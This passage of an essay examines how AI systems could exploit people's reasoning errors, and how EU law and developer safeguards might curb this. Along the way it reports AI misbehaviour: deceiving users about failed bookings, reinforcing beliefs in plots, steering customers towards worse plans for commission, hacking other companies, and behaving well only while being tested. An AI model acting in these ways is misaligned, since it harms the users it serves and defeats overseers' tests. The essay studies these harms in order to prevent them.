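Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The tests of material distortion and significant harm apply too, but a regulator does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission gives the example of an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific situation, but loneliness does not because anyone can experience it.

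By the same logic, ordinary errors of reasoning do not count as vulnerabilities. Nora forgets about her flatmate, but not because of her age, a disability or poverty. She has to rely on the first ban, which may well cover her, since the guidelines describe manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases. But the regulator then has more to prove, because the law treats a common error only as something a technique can exploit.

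Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average person in the group it targets. EU consumer law, on which the guidelines draw, describes the average consumer as "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this person's decisions, so the average consumer need not be the perfect reasoner of economic theory. The Commission has also advised courts to use behavioural evidence. A regulator could therefore use quantal response to estimate how many buyers would choose differently if the display were clear. When a system tailors its manipulation to one person, such as Nora, the regulator can consider the effect on her instead.

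Regulators have yet to settle these questions in practice. National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. At EU level, McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office and that the Commission lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks of AI. But the case that Euronews presented as the first test of the rules, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns hacking. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other companies, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that since 2 December 2026 Article 5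 has also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, but these latest additions do not concern reasoning errors either.

### Consumer law and small losses

Consumer law covers the small losses that the AI Act leaves out, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken, and even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it badly. The adviser's confusing display might well count as unfair. But the directive protects only consumers dealing with businesses, so it would not help a defendant whom a judge misjudges because somebody altered an AI system's explanations.

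The directive is hard to enforce. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) observes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the directive often already prohibits "dark patterns", interface designs that trick or pressure people, but that they have spread anyway because regulators have to prove unfairness case by case. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans such designs, but only on online platforms, and it excludes practices that the directive or data protection law already covers.

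On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the main changes. Article 10 would prohibit every trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A separate list of ten entries would ban particular designs outright, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without a new law. Regulators wouldn't have to argue about whether a listed design is unfair, but a system that experiments on its customers can find tricks that aren't listed, and regulators would still need the general ban for those.

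The proposal also widens the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people in a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age. However, Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch, and it is doubtful that a court would find an ordinary tiring day grave enough. Someone who simply mistimes her bills, like the naive customers in Heidhues and Kőszegi's bank example, would probably fall outside the definition. The rule on personalised prices is also narrow, because it applies only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty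 that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders don't have to find out.

All this is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Restricting what a human model is for

Developers can act earlier than regulators, by limiting the goals that a human model serves. In Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, one model of people supported both a partner that cheated them and a partner that shared fairly, so the choice of goal clearly matters. But a vague instruction to consider the customer's interests may achieve nothing. Suppose the phone adviser picks the display with the highest value of

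V + wU

where V is its own expected gain, U is the buyer's and w is the weight it gives to hers. Each buyer who switches from plan X to plan Y earns the adviser 3 and loses 2 herself. The adviser therefore keeps confusing her unless w is above 1.5. Even if it values her money exactly as much as its own, it picks the confusing display.

A firmer rule would let the adviser maximise its commission only among displays that leave her at least as well off as some reference display. If the reference is the ordinary display, the rule excludes the confusing one, and the adviser's expected gain falls from 1.35 to 0.81. The strictest version would have the adviser choose displays by U alone, so it would choose the clear one. The adviser would still use its knowledge of her mistakes to prevent them, so this version keeps all the help a human model can give.

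Both rules depend on an honest estimate of U, which requires inferring what she wants, and that inference can be wrong. The first also gives the company a reason to choose a bad reference display. The rule has to cover any part of the software that tests displays, since a sales record can serve as a crude human model.

### Keeping the system unsure of people

A system that aims to help can still do harm if it is too confident about what someone wants. Suppose the travel assistant has seen Nora take the direct train, which costs €10 more than the route with a change. It assigns a 70 per cent chance that avoiding a change is worth €15 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that she was just in a hurry that day and it is usually worth €2. Booking the direct train would leave her €5 better off in the first case and €8 worse off in the second, an average gain of €1.10. The assistant could instead ask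 her which train she prefers and book that one. If being asked annoys her as much as losing perhaps 50 cents, her average gain is €3 (0.7 × 5 − 0.5).

The assistant asks because it allows that her choices may have been mistakes. In this example, it should keep asking until it is about 94 per cent sure. Tian and colleagues' car becomes more cautious when its model of a driver fits badly, which shows that this kind of doubt can work in practice.

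But uncertainty helps only if the system considers the right alternatives. An assistant whose model doesn't account for people being in a hurry can become sure of the wrong answer and stop asking. Questions also take time and effort to answer, and their wording can affect the reply. Uncertainty about what a person wants also doesn't restrain an adviser whose goal is to earn commission, because it doesn't need to know what the person wants.

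### Approval after the fact

Training could also replace immediate ratings with judgments that people make later, when they know more. Williams and colleagues' model misled simulated users about failed bookings. If those users had rated it at the airport, they would have given it a thumbs-down for the lie. People who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted might also have given it lower ratings later.

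This evidence is indirect, and people don't notice all their errors on reflection. Claude had encouraged some users' belief in plots, and most of them would probably still have endorsed the conversation later. A system can also learn to shape the later judgment, as Alice's assistant might by soothing her worries about her health. Developers could ask for approval both beforehand and afterwards, but that might block changes of mind that are good for people. Late ratings are also slow and expensive to collect.

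A company could use them for a small sample of serious decisions, such as loans, and check whether its ordinary ratings lead to the same conclusions.

### Testing on simulated people

Before releasing a system, developers can test it on thousands of simulated people and check whether these people end up worse off than with a neutral system. No real person loses anything, so the tests can involve large debts or medical decisions, which research ethics rules out in experiments on people. Developers can also use an adversary like Dezfouli and colleagues' to search for weaknesses.

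Tests on simulated people can miss exploitation if the simulation is inaccurate. Dezfouli and colleagues' strategy for steering people towards one of two squares worked far less well on players simulated with Q-learning than on real people, so a tester who relied on that simulation might have approved it. Simulations built from language models may also understate the risk if the models choose more consistently than people do. If simulated buyers had ten times the precision of real ones, 12 per cent of them would choose the worse plan in a test of the phone adviser's confusing display, compared with 45 per cent of real buyers.

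Tests can easily miss harms that affect few users. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 simulated users has a 13 per cent chance of including none. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice in one conversation in 5,600. For a harm that rare, a tester would need about 16,800 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Testers should therefore include a larger share of vulnerable users than the population contains.

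Tests also have to simulate long relationships. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that people check an AI system less carefully after it has been right a few times, so a test of isolated decisions can miss errors that people would overlook later. They surveyed 9,275 papers on deliberate attacks against AI systems and found only nine that dealt with human factors in any depth. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider can test for such a harm, which may emerge only over time.

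A system may also learn to recognise a test and behave well until it is over, as the European Commission notes. A simulation accurate enough to reveal exploitation is also well suited to training a system to exploit people, which is how Dezfouli and colleagues used theirs. Failing a test is a strong reason to delay a system's release, provided real people share the weakness the test found, but passing doesn't rule out exploitation of mistakes that the simulated people could not make.

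### Labels, lessons and assistants

People could also defend themselves if they were told they were being steered. The AI Act requires providers to design chatbots that let people know they are talking to a machine, but according to the guidelines, some people will still be deceived or unable to resist. Salvi and colleagues' experiment supports that caution, since a warning and labels helped people spot promoted books but did not clearly stop them from choosing one. Much steering has no label, and people who saw Li and Yin's altered explanations rated them about the same as ordinary ones.

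The logit formula suggests one reason why labels have so little effect. A label may make a product less attractive, but a confusing display still makes it harder for the customer to compare that product with the alternatives. The table compares several remedies for the phone buyer, for whom plan X is worth 10 and plan Y is worth 8. The sizes of the effects are assumptions.

| Remedy | Chance that she picks the worse plan | Her expected gain |
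|---|---|---|
| None, with the confusing display (λ = 0.1) | 45% | 9.10 |
| A label that makes plan Y feel worse by 1 | 43% | 9.15 |
| Training that doubles her precision | 40% | 9.20 |
| A rule that requires the clear display (λ = 2) | 2% | 9.96 |
| An assistant that compares the plans with λ = 2 | 2% | 9.96 |

Training people to reason better looks like a weak protection against exploitation, even though doubling someone's precision would be an impressive result. Lessons in strategic reasoning do not always change how people play. A person's level of reasoning in one game is also a poor guide to their level in another, so a lesson about hotel fees may not help with insurance. Even customers who learn may not reward an honest seller, as Gabaix and Laibson's "curse of debiasing" implies.

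Off switches also require effort from people. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let people turn off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models, even though 58 per cent of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to them. She compares the result to cookie banners, which companies made difficult to navigate. Bounded rationality is a good argument for her position, because a protection that requires attention helps people least when they have none to spare.

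An assistant that shops for its user can compare every plan without getting tired. But it has to know what she wants, and it has to work for her. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade magazine's report on the proposal, describes rules meant to stop such assistants from becoming "double agents", in the words of the lawyer Christoph Busch. On first use, a customer would have to choose one of three settings:

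- She confirms every contract.
- She confirms only some kinds, for example those above a certain price.
- The assistant makes contracts without asking.

She could change the setting at any time. Even confirming every contract, which sounds safest, protects her very little if the assistant takes a commission and shows her no plan but Y. Sellers will also look for weaknesses in the assistants themselves, and people without a good assistant may become the main source of profit from hidden fees.

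### Closing the records

The last remedy would limit the data companies have for building models of people. The European Commission notes that more personal data increases the risk of manipulation. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more data than they need for a given purpose, and the Commission says this can help prevent personalised manipulation. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's example of competing banks, every customer does better when the banks cannot tell who is naive, which gives this remedy some support.

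Restrictions on keeping profiles do much less against tricks that work on nearly everyone. Decisions from a few dozen people per task were enough for Li and Yin's model, and the chatbots that sold books needed no separate behavioural records. A company barred from keeping profiles can still test which of two displays sells more.

Good uses would suffer too. Carroll and colleagues trained a better AI partner for a cooking game on recordings of people playing together. A bank has to know which customers mistime their bill payments before it can send them reminders. Zhu and colleagues needed more than 90,000 decisions to discover that people become less precise in complex games, and an assistant needs findings like this to know when to slow a customer down.

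Research on exploitation depends on such records. In a statement from CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency, Dezfouli said that understanding how people choose would help researchers to "better detect and avoid patterns which could be misused". Under a blanket ban, companies would still learn from their daily sales, but outside researchers would have no data to check them against. A better rule would limit profiles of individuals while giving independent researchers access to pooled or anonymised records. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations shows that researchers can protect users' privacy on a large scale, although in that case Claude's developer was examining its own product.
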